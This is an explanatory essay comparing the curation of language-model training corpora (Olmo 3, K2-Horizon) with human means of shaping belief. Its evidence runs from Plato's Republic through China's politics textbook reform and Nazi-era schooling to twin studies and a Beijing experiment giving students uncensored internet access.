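# Curating a language model's training text compared with controlling what people learn

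## The claim and how to test it

Whoever decides what other people read and hear has some control over what they come to think. One of the earliest written plans for using that control fully is in Plato's *Republic*, a dialogue from the fourth century BC about justice and the ideal city. Near the end of Book VII, Socrates describes what he calls the quickest and easiest way for philosophers who had come to power to found such a city. They would send everyone over the age of ten into the countryside and keep the children, who "will be unaffected by the habits of their parents" (in the translation in *The Complete Plato*). The philosophers would then raise the children in their own customs and laws.

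Earlier, in Book II, Plato has Socrates describe what the children would hear instead. He proposes "a censorship over our storymakers", in which the founders approve or reject each tale and nurses and mothers tell the children the approved ones. Most of the stories then in circulation would be dropped, including some of the best known in Homer and Hesiod. His reason is that adults can shape a young child however they wish, and that opinions formed at that age tend to be "indelible and unalterable".

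The plan combines three tools that many societies have used separately. A canon is a set of works that a community treats as the ones to learn from, like the accepted list. A curriculum fixes what learners study and in what order. Socrates puts stories before gymnastics and makes students wait until thirty for philosophical argument. Censorship is when an authority removes material that people would otherwise meet. Pupils at a school with a strict curriculum still go home in the evening, so the plan exiles the parents to remove their influence. Exile can't remove it completely, because a nine-year-old has already spent nine years in the old city.

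A language model is a program that learns to predict text, and chatbots are language models with some further training. The developer assembles all the text a model learns from, called the corpus, and curates it by removing, adding or repeating text. A model has no parents to teach it anything else, so its corpus seems the most likely example of a canon with no outside source. Experiments and audits from 2025 and 2026 have made it possible to test whether curation is a stronger form of control than any human canon, curriculum or censorship.

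### How a developer trains a model

Training starts from a network whose weights, the numbers that determine its output, are random. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the developer runs text through the network in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. At each position the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and training then shifts the weights slightly so that the token that did come next gets a higher one. The quantity that training drives down is the average, over the corpus, of

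−log P(next token | the tokens before it)

A model does well on this measure if it accurately predicts the text of both an astronomy textbook and a flat-earth forum, whether or not the text is true.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives the amounts of training text for a family of six open models. The team pretrained the largest on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in other languages. Midtraining, a shorter stage of the same kind of training on more selected text, added about 1.9 trillion tokens, weighted toward long documents, reasoning, code and records of AI agents at work.

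Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers train the model on example answers, often also on pairs of answers in which one is better, and finally on rewards. In training on rewards, called reinforcement learning, the model acts or answers, a program or another model scores the result, and training makes successful behavior more likely. The K2 Team trained copies of its largest model in sandboxes, with search engines and in conversations with simulated users. This produced five specialists, which the team merged into a single model and then trained on demonstrations.

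New text can reach a finished model in two further ways. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of text or examples. The system can also use retrieval, which adds documents such as web search results to the model's input while it answers. Retrieval doesn't change the weights, but the documents can include text that was not in any of the training data.

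### Removing, adding and repeating text

Developers rarely publish their corpora, so the best view of curation in practice comes from the few that do, such as the Allen Institute for AI. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a process that started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Blocklists and simple rules removed spam, adult content, text in languages other than English, and documents that were repetitive or of unusual length, which left 38.8 billion. Deleting exact and near copies left 9.7 billion. After sampling, 3.15 billion web documents went into training, a little over 1 percent of the starting number.

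These filters weren't neutral, even though none of them screened for opinions. The program that scored documents for quality was trained to recognize it largely from collections of explanatory answers and chatbot conversations, and science and software make up a far larger share of the final mix than of the web.

To control how often text was repeated, Ettinger and colleagues sorted the web pages into 24 topics, including politics, and divided each topic into 20 levels of quality. They could then choose how often the text in each of the 480 bins would appear. In one example, the worst 40 percent of documents are dropped and the best 5 percent appear seven times. The team used this method to raise test scores, but the same method would let a developer repeat political text more or less often, or sort the pages by viewpoint.

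The text that developers add is mostly synthetic, meaning that it is generated by programs, usually other language models. By Ettinger and colleagues' token counts, about 58 percent of Olmo 3's 100-billion-token midtraining mix consists of synthetic mathematics problems, question-and-answer pairs and worked reasoning. The K2 Team made synthetic text a main part of its pretraining data. Its pipelines produced roughly 10 trillion synthetic tokens, and four of its models share a corpus of 22 trillion tokens.

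### The claim

The claim that curation is the stronger form of control rests on three premises:

1. The corpus is nearly all of the model's upbringing.
2. The curator decides all of the corpus.
3. The model has no family, peers, experience or inborn dispositions to set against the corpus.

From these it is supposed to follow that curation controls more than any human regime did.

Premise 1 looks about right when training is measured in tokens. The last round of demonstrations for the largest *K2-Horizon* model came to 330 billion tokens, 2 percent of what pretraining and midtraining used. When training is measured in computing time, whether the premise holds depends on the kind of model. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, added up the GPU hours that went into Olmo 3. The base of the larger model took about 1.12 million hours, including one shared round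 of worked examples. The version without extended reasoning took only about 7,000 more. The version that reasons at length before it answers took about 97,000 more, or 8 percent of its total.

Nearly all of that extra work was reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from the scores of its own attempts rather than from the corpus. The attempts in this case averaged over 10,000 tokens each, and Morrison and colleagues attribute 87 percent of the energy in the reasoning model's separate post-training to generating them. The method gives the model little information. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes this as the key difference between reinforcement learning and pretraining. Pretraining gives the model something to learn from at every token, whereas a verdict of right or wrong on a 10,000-token attempt carries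 at most one bit.

Still, neither computing time nor bits measure how much a stage changes behavior. In the same project, reinforcement learning raised scores for following instructions by 8 to 13 points over the previous stage, and it would take experiments to find out whether it can change a model's values in the same way. Post-training competes with the pretraining text for influence over the model, but much of the premise still holds because the same developer usually picks the demonstrations and designs the rewards, whereas a school has no such authority over parents.

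Premise 2 is true in principle, since no sentence gets into a corpus unless the developer lets it in. But a person looking at one document per second, without sleep, would need about 300 years to get through the 9.7 billion documents in the Olmo 3 pool. In practice, the curator chooses rules for selecting documents rather than judging each document individually.

Filtering rules miss some unwanted text even when the developer knows its exact wording. Developers try to keep standard test questions out of the corpus, because a model trained on them gets an inflated score. The K2 Team scanned its training data for such questions and removed tens of thousands of documents, most of which contained near-exact copies. The team notes that this method will not find paraphrased or translated questions. An idea has no fixed wording, so it should be harder to detect than a test question.

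Training text also often has more than one curator. The team took much of its web text from collections that the chip company Nvidia had prepared, and so inherited Nvidia's choices. It discarded the parts that Nvidia had rated below medium-high, and about three quarters of what it kept was synthetic text that Nvidia's researchers had generated from web pages.

Premise 3 is mostly right about influences outside the corpus. A network with random weights has no loyalties, and nobody privately teaches it anything outside its training. Reinforcement learning provides something like experience, though in an environment the developer built, and retrieval exposes the model to outsiders' writing after training. The premise is much weaker about influences inside the corpus.

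### One channel is not one voice

A developer who trains a model on web text controls what reaches it, much as a state broadcaster controls its channel. But the broadcaster also writes its programs, whereas the web text was written by millions of people who disagree about nearly everything. They include the families, peers and dissenters that the model supposedly lacks, and the model gets far more of their words than any child hears. For example, a child in a village with one church hears one kind of sermon, while a web corpus contains sermons from hundreds of denominations, replies to them, and memoirs by people who left.

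Dissent therefore stays in the training text unless someone finds and removes it, including where a text quotes it to argue against it. On this view, a model trained on an ordinary web corpus learns from less controlled material than most people do growing up, so the comparison with Plato's founders fits people's upbringing better than the model's training.

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, drew random samples from the training text of three families of open models, leaving out code and mathematics, and had two language models label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. In the pretraining and midtraining corpora, 3.1 to 4.5 percent of documents were labeled left-leaning and 1.4 to 2.2 percent right-leaning. Both ranges are probably too low, because the labeling caught only 59 percent of the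 left-leaning articles and 75 percent of the right-leaning ones in a test set of news articles.

So both sides are present, but unequally. Even a small percentage of a large corpus can be a lot of text. The pretraining mix for Olmo 3 contains roughly 3.2 billion web pages, academic papers and encyclopedia articles. If 2.17 percent of them lean right, as in the study's sample, that is about 70 million documents.

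The same study gives a reason not to rely too heavily on this. Ceron and colleagues also compared the text with the models' answers. For each of eight policy issues, such as migration or social welfare, they scored a corpus as (S − O)/(S + O), where S is the number of documents that support a position and O the number that oppose it. They gave the models statements from European voting-advice questionnaires, in 72 wordings each, and scored the answers on a similar scale. Across the eight issues, the corpus scores and the model scores correlated at 0.88 on average. Eight issues are few, and one of the three model families (Pythia) showed no significant correlation. The correlation also doesn't establish that changing the text would change the answers. But the result is consistent with a model usually giving the majority's opinion when asked for its own, even though the minority's documents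 are all in the training text.

Ordinary curation seems to have done little to change which stance was in the majority. Different teams filtered the corpora differently, yet the corpora leaned the same way on the eight issues and differed mainly in how strongly. The post-training text was more one-sided. In the example answers used to train Olmo 3, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by more than six to one, compared with less than two to one in its pretraining text. This may be partly because far fewer people help write post-training examples than write the web.

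Synthetic text weakens the objection in another way. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS wrote all of one K2 Team collection, which consists of 1.5 trillion tokens of mathematical reasoning rewritten as debates, interviews and conversations between students. When the team had the same model invent programming exercises, 73 percent of them ended with "Good luck!", which the team then deleted. The team also worked hard to vary the prompts and based much of its synthetic text on web documents, and by its own measure of repetitiveness the final text came close to natural text. But that measure covers wording, and a habit of judgment that ran through trillions of tokens would be harder to spot and delete than a repeated phrase.

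So a single channel can carry many viewpoints, as long as the text comes from many people and nobody selects it by opinion. The developer controls both conditions.

### Five measures

The argument uses three premises about what goes into a learner to reach a conclusion about what the learner is like afterwards. Five measures distinguish what goes in from the result, and they apply to both people and models. The right-hand column of the table shows the scores for the city that Socrates describes.

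| Measure | Definition | In Socrates' city |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The share of a learner's input that the curator decides | Close to total once the parents have gone |
| Leakage | Unwanted material that reaches the learner despite the curator | Whatever the children remember from up to ten years at home |
| Effect | How far curation changes what the learner knows or how it behaves | Large, by assumption; nobody has founded the city |
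| Durability | How well that change survives later learning | "Indelible" in Book II, less so in Book VII |
| Resistance | What in the learner works against accepting the curated material | The ability to follow an argument |

The last two entries come from a worry that Socrates himself raises. He imagines a young man who has learned from the lawgiver what is honorable. Someone asks him to define it and refutes his answer, again and again, until he thinks it no more honorable than shameful and stops obeying. This is why students in the city have to be thirty before they take up philosophical argument. Even in the original plan, controlling everything children learn doesn't guarantee what they will believe as adults.

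Effect is the measure that needs the most care. People who grew up under a censor differ from neighboring populations in many other ways, so researchers need a natural comparison, such as a reform that reached some school cohorts before others. With language models, researchers can create the comparison themselves by training two models from the same starting point on corpora that differ in a single respect. Any difference in behavior beyond the chance variation between runs is the effect. The effect is therefore easier to isolate in models, but not necessarily larger.

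"Effect" also covers both knowledge of facts and dispositions, meaning tendencies to act or judge in a certain way. A curator might succeed with one but not the other.

Durability is measured in years of later life for people, and for models by the amount of later training or the documents that retrieval supplies. Resistance is the hardest to observe directly. People discount sources they distrust, but whether a model does anything comparable with its training text needs to be tested.

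### A worked example

Some arithmetic shows why high coverage doesn't settle the matter. The numbers in it are invented.

Suppose a learner meets N items, where an item can be a page, a lesson or a conversation, and an unwanted idea would naturally turn up in a fraction p of them. A curator decides a share c of the items and filters that share, but misses a fraction m of the items that carry the idea. In the part the curator doesn't control, the idea turns up at its natural rate, which gives N × p × (1 − c) exposures. In the controlled part only the misses get through, which gives N × p × c × m. Added together:

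exposures = N × p × [(1 − c) + c × m]

Suppose the idea occurs in one item in a thousand (p = 0.001) and the filter misses one in a hundred of those items (m = 0.01). A person meets 100,000 items, and the curator controls half of them (c = 0.5). This person would meet the idea 100 times without the filter and about 50 times with it. A model is trained on a billion items, and the curator controls all of them (c = 1). The idea would appear a million times in the model's training text without the filter and 10,000 times with it.

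The model is much more sheltered from the idea than the person when measured by share, since the idea makes up one in 100,000 of the model's items and about one in 2,000 of the person's. But the person is more sheltered when measured by count, because the model has been exposed to the idea about 200 times as often.

The two curators also face different problems. Even a perfect filter would hardly help the person's curator, because the person would still meet the idea 50 times in the half that nobody controls. The model's 10,000 exposures all come from items the filter missed. To reduce them to 50, the filter could miss no more than one item in 20,000.

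The formula gives a talk with a trusted relative the same weight as a page of spam, and it has no term for opposing text that the curator adds or repeats. But it does isolate a question the comparison depends on, which is whether share or count matters more.

Either the share of documents expressing an idea or their absolute count could matter more. Pretraining minimizes average loss over the whole corpus, so where documents conflict on a subject, the model should tend to adopt the more common view, which makes share important. But a rare fact may have nothing contradicting it. If 10,000 documents explain how to make a particular compound and none explains it wrongly, it matters little that they are only one in 100,000, because they are all the corpus has on the subject. Plausibly, share has more effect on a model's dispositions, and count on its knowledge. If so, a filter like the one in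 the example could change which opinion the model gives by default but leave it able to explain the unwanted idea in detail.

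## School curricula: China's politics textbooks and schools under Nazi rule

A curriculum has much lower coverage than a training corpus because pupils spend only part of the day at school. The best evidence that it can still change what pupils believe comes from China, where the government rewrote its high-school politics textbooks and introduced them in different provinces at different times.

### A reform that came province by province

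Between 2004 and 2010, every Chinese province except Shanghai switched its senior high schools to new textbooks. Each switch applied only to entering students. Those already enrolled finished with the old books and took a college entrance exam based on them.

Officials were open about wanting to shape beliefs. A 2004 memo from the State Council, China's highest administrative body, called schools "the primary channel" for ideological and moral education. Tian Xinming, who chaired the committee that rewrote the politics books, expected them to "influence an entire generation of young people". Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and ideology*, compared the government's documents with the old and new books and identified five aims:

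- **Governance:** students should see officials as bound by law and worthy of trust.
- **Political institutions:** they should see China as a "socialist democracy", in which citizens take part in an orderly way under the Communist Party's leadership.
- **Economic institutions:** they should prefer a market that the state corrects to a free one.
- **Identity:** they should share a national identity that joins the Han majority and the ethnic minorities.
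- **Environment:** they should care more about protecting it.

The new wording followed these aims closely. "Democracy" appeared 11 times in the old books and 282 times in the new ones, and "election" rose from 2 to 120. "Market economy" fell from 208 to 67. The framework for the entrance exam changed to match, so students had a strong reason to learn the new material.

In April and May 2013, Cantoni and colleagues emailed a survey to every undergraduate at Peking University, one of China's most selective universities. A little under a fifth (1,954 students) replied. Of these, 619 had used the old textbooks and 1,335 had used the new ones. When shown pictures of textbook covers, about 94 percent picked the one that their province and starting year predicted.

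Suppose a province switched in 2008. Its students who started in 2007 used the old books, and those who started in 2008 used the new ones. The researchers' method takes the difference between the two groups and subtracts the difference between the same two years in provinces where nothing changed. For all provinces at once, this becomes:

attitude = cohort average + province average + β × (1 if the student used the new books, otherwise 0) + individual variation

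β is the effect of the new books. Neither lasting differences between provinces nor nationwide changes from one year to the next can produce it. Some other event could bias β only if it affected students who started in the year of the switch much more than those one year ahead of them, and did so in province after province.

Both groups went to state schools and grew up with the same censored media, so β measures only the effect of changing from one official curriculum to another. The total effect of growing up with an official curriculum could be considerably larger.

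### What the textbooks changed

The table gives β in standard deviations, a measure of how widely students' answers spread. If answers follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.25 moves a student from the middle of the old distribution to about its 60th percentile. A positive β is a shift in the direction the government wanted. The p-values give the probability of a difference at least this large if the textbooks had no effect. The first p-value assumes that only students from the same province and year share chance influences, and the second allows all students from a province to share them.

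| Outcome | Effect | p, by province and year | p, by province |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government officials | 0.25 | 0.006 | 0.062 |
| Belief that officials are civic-minded and bribery is rare | 0.16 | 0.015 | 0.048 |
| Belief that China is democratic | 0.21 | 0.004 | 0.030 |
| Doubt about unrestricted democracy | 0.16 | 0.067 | 0.190 |
| Naming participation first as a feature of democracy | 0.10 | 0.155 | 0.258 |
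| Skepticism about free markets | 0.19 | 0.034 | 0.074 |
| Inclusive view of ethnic minorities | 0.06 | 0.401 | 0.550 |
| Feeling Chinese rather than a world citizen | 0.07 | 0.510 | 0.568 |
| Concern for the environment | −0.16 | 0.104 | 0.166 |
| Political activity | 0.08 | 0.376 | 0.480 |
| Avoiding stocks and bonds | 0.21 | 0.006 | 0.054 |
| Having worked with minority students | 0.01 | 0.957 | 0.926 |

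The government largely achieved its aims on governance, political institutions and the economy. The evidence is weaker by the second p-value, which is slightly above the usual cutoff of 0.05 for trust and for skepticism about markets. Cantoni and colleagues don't think this changes their conclusions, and they got results close to those in the first column when they reshuffled the introduction dates among provinces 10,000 times. The direction of the effects is better established than their size. For trust in officials, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.42.

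The pattern of answers also suggests that the books' content was responsible. Trust rose for all six government institutions in the survey, from the central government to the police, but trust in banks, foreign investors, non-governmental organizations and people in general didn't change.

Another measure of the effect's size is the persuasion rate, the share of people who adopted a view among those who would not otherwise have held it. It was 47 percent for trust in local government, 24 percent for skepticism about markets and 17.5 percent for seeing China as democratic. The median across all the questions was 8 percent. Cantoni and colleagues cite estimates of 3 to 8 percent for the effect of Fox News on American voters. Students studied the textbooks for years and took an exam at the end, so a higher rate isn't surprising.

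The curriculum failed on two topics, the environment and identity. The books hardly mentioned the environment ("environmental protection" appears four times), and the researchers suggest that students may have seen protecting it as competing with economic growth. On identity, repeating an idea was evidently not enough to make students adopt it. The term for the Chinese nation as one people went from 1 appearance to 100, and "homeland" from 1 to 51, with no clear effect on how students saw themselves or minorities. Perhaps they had already learned who they were from their families and their language, whereas few seventeen-year-olds have firm views on the courts.

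Students also learned facts from the new textbooks. Those who used them were 8 percentage points more likely to know that villages elect their heads, and they scored 0.20 standard deviations higher on an index of two such questions. The effect on attitudes was about the same size, so there is no sign that this curriculum conveyed knowledge better than it changed dispositions.

The students' answers probably reflect what they thought and not only what they had learned to say, though some recitation can't be ruled out. Cantoni and colleagues took most of their questions from existing social surveys so that they wouldn't look like exam questions, and students answered in private. Many were willing to be critical, with 65 percent rating their trust in local government at 3 or lower out of 5. The curriculum's effects were no larger among more cautious students, who would have the most reason to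 give safe answers.

How far the results apply beyond Peking University is less clear. Its students had learned their textbooks unusually well, which would make the effects larger than elsewhere, but they have a reputation for being liberal and critical of the government, which would make the effects smaller. A paper survey of 347 students who had ignored the first survey gave similar estimates for governance and markets. Its estimate for doubt about unrestricted democracy had the opposite sign from the first survey's, but with so few students, all these estimates are very imprecise.

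### From attitudes to behavior

The evidence on behavior is mixed. Students who had used the new books were 5.5 percentage points less likely to have invested in stocks, which fits their greater skepticism about markets. This is a large difference, since only about one in ten students had ever invested in stocks. But they were no more likely to have worked with minority students, and the small rise in political activity, such as voting or joining political groups, could easily be due to chance.

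Students had few opportunities to act on their political views. Beijing had last held a local People's Congress election in 2011, before the first-year students arrived. Cantoni and colleagues therefore used the Asian Barometer, a survey of the general population. Among mainland Chinese respondents who had finished high school, those with one standard deviation more trust in local government were 2 percentage points less likely to attend protests, from a base of about 3 percent. They calculate that the new textbooks might make students 15 to 20 percent less likely to protest or refuse to pay taxes. This assumes that trust causes the difference. Grievances against local officials may lead people both to distrust them and to protest, in which case a textbook that raised trust would reduce protest by less.

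### Germans who grew up under the Nazis

The estimate of the effect in China relies on answers from students who had left school only about one to three years earlier. *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) covers a much longer period. The Nazi regime of 1933 to 1945 taught racial ideology throughout the curriculum, not just in biology. Children also had to join the Hitler Youth, whose training handbook covered race in 45 of its 105 pages.

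The German General Social Survey included seven questions about Jews in 1996 and 2006, 51 and 61 years after the Nazi regime fell. Voigtländer and Voth used the answers of about 5,300 people in 264 towns and cities whose parents and grandparents were German. They counted people as committed antisemites if they chose 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale for all three questions that were asked only about Jews: whether Jews have too much influence in the world, are partly to blame for their own persecution, and exploit their status as victims. About 4 percent of the sample met this definition.

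About 10 percent of Germans born in the 1930s were committed antisemites, compared with 3.6 percent of everyone else. After adjusting for education, sex and other characteristics, Voigtländer and Voth estimate a gap of 5.8 percentage points. Part of this gap exists because younger Germans are generally less antisemitic than older ones. When the 1930s cohort is compared only with others born before 1950, the gap is 3.9 points. That estimate may be too low, because the comparison group includes people born in the 1920s, who also grew up partly under Nazi rule.

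The results for the 1920s cohort are a weak point. Someone born in 1925 had eight years of schooling under the Nazis, whereas someone born in 1939 was six when the war ended, so the effect should be larger for the older cohort. Germans born in the 1920s did give more antisemitic answers on average than other Germans, and the women among them were more likely to be committed antisemites, but the men were not. Voigtländer and Voth argue that the most fanatical young men volunteered for the Waffen-SS and died in it, and they show that fewer men of this age survived in places with more antisemitic activity. This explanation is plausible, but they needed it to account for a result that didn't fit.

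A difference between cohorts also can't isolate the effect of schooling. People born in the 1930s lived through bombing, defeat and occupation as children, which might also have affected their views. Comparing districts helps, because there is no obvious reason such experiences would vary with local election results from fifty years earlier.

### Home and neighborhood

From the 1890s, parties with an exclusively anti-Jewish program ran in German elections, and in some districts they won more than 40 percent of the vote. Voigtländer and Voth used their average share from 1890 to 1912 as a measure of local prejudice before the Nazis. The gap between people born in the 1930s and everyone else grew with this share. With controls for personal and town characteristics, their estimates amount to:

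gap in committed antisemitism = 4.3 points + 0.4 points × vote share in percent

Growing up under the Nazis was associated with 4.3 points more committed antisemitism in districts where these parties had won no votes, and about 8 points more where they had won 10 percent.

So local prejudice amplified what children learned at school. Voigtländer and Voth think this supports a claim by Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, that propaganda works only when it broadly agrees with what people already believe. The 4.3 points suggest that "only" is too strong. But some of the districts counted as zero may also have been prejudiced, because the researchers assigned zero wherever the parties had no candidate.

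The numbers of radio subscribers, cinema seats and Nazi Party members per head varied by place but had no measurable relation to how antisemitic a town's children became. Voigtländer and Voth conclude that schools and youth organizations were the main influence on the children. They infer this by elimination, because every child went through both, which left no comparison group.

A less prejudiced home could weaken the effect of Nazi schooling for the same reason that a prejudiced one strengthened it. Alfons Heck, a former Hitler Youth leader whose memoirs Voigtländer and Voth quote, wrote that his generation had no chance unless their parents "were brave enough to resist the tide", and that few were. The district votes can't show when homes had this weakening effect. Parents and neighbors may have contradicted the lessons at the time, which would be resistance, or talked the children out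 of them after 1945, which would be a limit on how long the lessons lasted.

Either way, a simple count of exposures, like the one in the worked example above, is incomplete, because lessons in Germany seem to have had more effect on children who heard the same thing at home.

Cantoni and colleagues looked for similar differences in China and found none. The new textbooks raised trust in officials by 0.24 standard deviations among students who got news from foreign websites at least once a month, and by 0.25 among those who rarely did. Having a parent in the Communist Party also made no significant difference. But the margin of error on each comparison is about plus or minus 0.19, nearly as large as the effect, so the study could have missed a considerable weakening of the textbooks' effect in some groups. Students also choose whether to read foreign news, a problem that a later experiment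 in Beijing avoided by giving students uncensored internet access.

Family also influenced the Chinese students' views. In a summary of an earlier version of the study for VoxEU, a site where economists present their research, Cantoni and colleagues estimated that having party-member parents moved students' belief in Chinese democracy by 10 percent of a standard deviation, compared with about 25 percent for the new curriculum. Party membership is a crude measure of what parents say at home, so the comparison doesn't establish that textbooks matter more than parents.

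### What twins show about upbringing

Twins offer a way to separate a family's influence from inherited differences. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins share half on average, while both kinds usually grow up in one home. Alford, Funk and Hibbing (2005), in *Are Political Orientations Genetically Transmitted?*, applied the comparison to political attitudes in a large sample of American twins. The standard model splits the variation in an attitude into a genetic part (A), a part from the environment that twins share (C), and everything else (E):

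correlation between identical twins = A + C

correlation between fraternal twins = A/2 + C

A + C + E = 1

With invented correlations of 0.6 for identical twins and 0.4 for fraternal twins, A is 0.4, C is 0.2 and E is 0.4.

*Genetic and environmental transmission of political attitudes over a life time* (Hatemi, Funk and colleagues, 2009) combined data on twins followed through childhood and adolescence with data on adult twins. It found no genetic influence on political attitudes before adulthood. The influence of the shared family environment grew markedly between the ages of 9 and 17. Among twins who had left home, a sizeable genetic influence appeared in their early twenties and remained stable through adult life.

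If this is right, a family can keep its children politically similar while they live together, but some of that similarity disappears when they leave home and their inborn differences start to show. A curator who relied on early upbringing would face the same problem, since people may drift toward views that suit their temperament once they have a choice.

The usual objection is that parents and friends may treat identical twins more alike than fraternal ones. The model assumes that they don't, so it would attribute any resulting similarity to genes. Smith, Alford and colleagues (2012) tested purely environmental explanations with a new source of data and found little support for them. Several of them had also written the earlier twin studies, so they were defending their own method. The model also assumes that fraternal twins share half of the relevant genes. They may share more, because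 couples often have similar political views, and the model would then underestimate A.

Hatemi and colleagues' results fit the idea that leaving home lets inborn differences emerge, but they can't establish it, because the study did not follow the same twins into adulthood and people who move out may differ from those who stay.

A large genetic share also doesn't mean that an attitude is fixed. Heritability rises when environments become more alike, as Hecker (2012) explains in *Inheriting our politics part 1* using the example of height. Rich countries have largely removed malnutrition, so most of the remaining variation in height there is genetic, even though better food helped make people taller. By the same logic, a perfectly uniform curriculum would raise the heritability of attitudes, however far it had moved everyone's opinions.

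The influence of genes on political views can also depend on what people know. The researcher Kalmoe, quoted in PsyPost's *New research indicates political knowledge facilitates the expression of innate ideological predispositions*, found that genes accounted for 74 percent of the variation in political views among the most knowledgeable twins and 29 percent among the less knowledgeable half. People may need information to turn a temperament into political opinions. If so, a censor who withholds that information might weaken an inborn source of dissent without changing anyone's temperament.

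Family influence can fade in people's twenties even though Nazi schooling left traces for half a century, because twin studies measure why people of similar age differ from one another. Lessons that reach every child shift the whole cohort without adding to those differences, so a twin study could miss their effect entirely.

### School curricula on the five measures

Compared with a model's developer, a school looks weakest in coverage, the share of a learner's reading that it controls, but coverage alone is a poor guide to effect. Cantoni and colleagues count about 172,000 words in the new Chinese books on economics, politics and culture, roughly the length of a long novel, and much of the text on economics and politics carried over from the old editions. This small part of a teenager's reading still shifted trust in officials by a quarter of a standard deviation, probably because teachers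 went through it line by line and an exam depended on it.

| Measure | China's politics textbooks | Schools under Nazi rule |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Low: a few books in one subject | Higher: the whole curriculum and a compulsory youth organization |
| Leakage | High: families, friends and foreign websites | Lower, and mainly through parents and neighbors |
| Effect | About 0.2 standard deviations on three of five aims, and as much on facts | Committed antisemitism 4 to 6 points higher |
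| Durability | At least one to three years | At least five decades |
| Resistance | No clear effect of parents' politics or foreign news; none of the intended change on identity or the environment | Smaller effect where there was little antisemitism before the regime |

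## Outside media added and removed: Beijing students and East German viewers

In the textbook study, students decided for themselves whether to read foreign news. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) instead chose at random which students in Beijing would get free access to the uncensored internet. East Germany is the reverse case, because most of the country could watch West German television but hills and distance kept the signal out of a few areas. In both places, researchers could estimate how one outside source affects people living under censorship.

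### Free access in Beijing

China's Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites, was easy to get around in 2015. Tools for doing so were free or cost up to $25 a month, yet only about 3 percent of Chinese internet users regularly bought one. According to the 2018 draft of their paper, Chen and Yang recruited 1,807 undergraduates, most of them at one of China's top universities. They set aside the 331 who already used such a tool and randomly divided the other 1,476 into four groups.

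| Group | Students | Free access for 18 months | Encouragement to read foreign news for 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 185 | No | No |
| Encouragement only | 328 | No | Yes |
| Access only | 313 | Yes | No |
| Access and encouragement | 650 | Yes | Yes |

The free tool was one of the best on the market and took less than a minute to set up. With the students' knowledge, it also logged their visits to foreign websites, so the researchers didn't have to rely on what students remembered reading.

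Students received the encouragement in newsletters over two phases of two months each. In the first, the newsletters introduced blocked news sites and described how Chinese and foreign outlets often report sensitive events differently. The second included four quizzes, and a student could earn $2.50 on each by finding an answer on the front page of the *New York Times* Chinese edition, which took a couple of minutes.

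Only 55 percent of the access-only group activated the tool, despite repeated reminders. By comparison, 86 percent of the students who won a free subscription to Youku, a Chinese video service, activated it within a week, so inconvenience doesn't explain the low rate. Those who actively used the tool spent about 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, with Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter at the top. They spent almost no time on foreign news sites, and fewer than 5 percent visited one regularly. Some may have come across political news on Twitter or YouTube, where the logs don't show individual pages. But their total time on foreign sites didn't rise when politically sensitive events were in the news.

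Fear of the government doesn't seem to be the main reason either. Most students who used the tool visited pornographic sites with it, although they knew about the logging. In the encouraged group, a $2.50 prize was enough to get students to open a banned newspaper.

The newsletters describing foreign news sites had no visible effect on reading. The quizzes increased it, and while they ran, students who had activated the tool averaged 5.6 minutes a week on the *New York Times*. Reading stayed up after the payments stopped in March 2016. It was 3.4 minutes a week higher across the whole group with access and encouragement, including those who never activated the tool, than in the access-only group. In May 2016, during the 50th anniversary of the Cultural Revolution, which Chinese media hardly covered, encouraged students spent about 9 minutes on the paper and access-only students about 2, according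 to the American Economic Association's *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019).

Chen and Yang's explanation is that students had underestimated foreign news and learned its value by reading it. The encouraged students came to trust foreign outlets more, and the amount they would pay for access rose by about a third. When the free subscriptions ended after 18 months, 23 percent of them paid to renew. The access-only students read almost no foreign news, but some of them also planned to keep their access, so news wasn't the only attraction.

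It is less clear why interest was so low to begin with. Yang, who grew up in China, told the American Economic Association that a generation raised on a blocked internet may not want foreign information. If so, early censorship makes later censorship easier, because the censor no longer has to close every gap. But ordinary indifference could produce much the same result. Chen and Yang cite an estimate that even the *New York Times*' paying subscribers in the United States spent only about 13 minutes a week on its website. The experiment could not separate the two explanations because it had no comparison group of similar students who had grown up without the firewall.

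### What reading changed

In April 2017, more than a year after the last quiz, the students with access and encouragement correctly answered on average 0.9 more of seven questions about recent censored events than the other students did, but they did no better on events that Chinese media had covered. They rated their trust in the central government 1.58 points lower on a scale of 0 to 10. Among the students who hadn't received both treatments, 21.1 percent planned to apply to graduate schools abroad, and the share was 13.5 percentage points higher among those who had. The students who received both treatments also talked about politics more, but were no more likely to report protesting or voting in local elections.

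These are large effects for so little reading. An extra 3.4 minutes a week from March 2016 to April 2017 comes to about three hours per student. The encouraged students also spent more time on Wikipedia, but the added text was still tiny compared with everything else they read in those months. The median persuasion rate was about 45 percent, compared with 8 percent for the new politics textbooks, though the textbook study compared two official curricula and this one compared censored with uncensored news.

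Students may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. At the start, Chen and Yang tested for dishonest answers by asking half the students directly whether they completely trusted the central government and letting the other half answer in a way that hid individual replies. About 69 percent said no by the direct method and 70 percent by the hidden one. The experiment itself could still have changed how students answered later. Questions that paid students for accuracy provide better evidence. Students could win up to $3 for a good forecast of China's economic growth in 2017, and the encouraged group's average forecast was 5.9 percent, about 0.9 percentage points below the others'.

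Foreign news didn't make students more accurate about everything. The encouraged group's average forecast for the Shanghai stock index at the end of 2017 was about 260 points too low, whereas the other students' was only about 55 points too high. Outside news can have its own slant, so a change of belief after reading it isn't always a correction.

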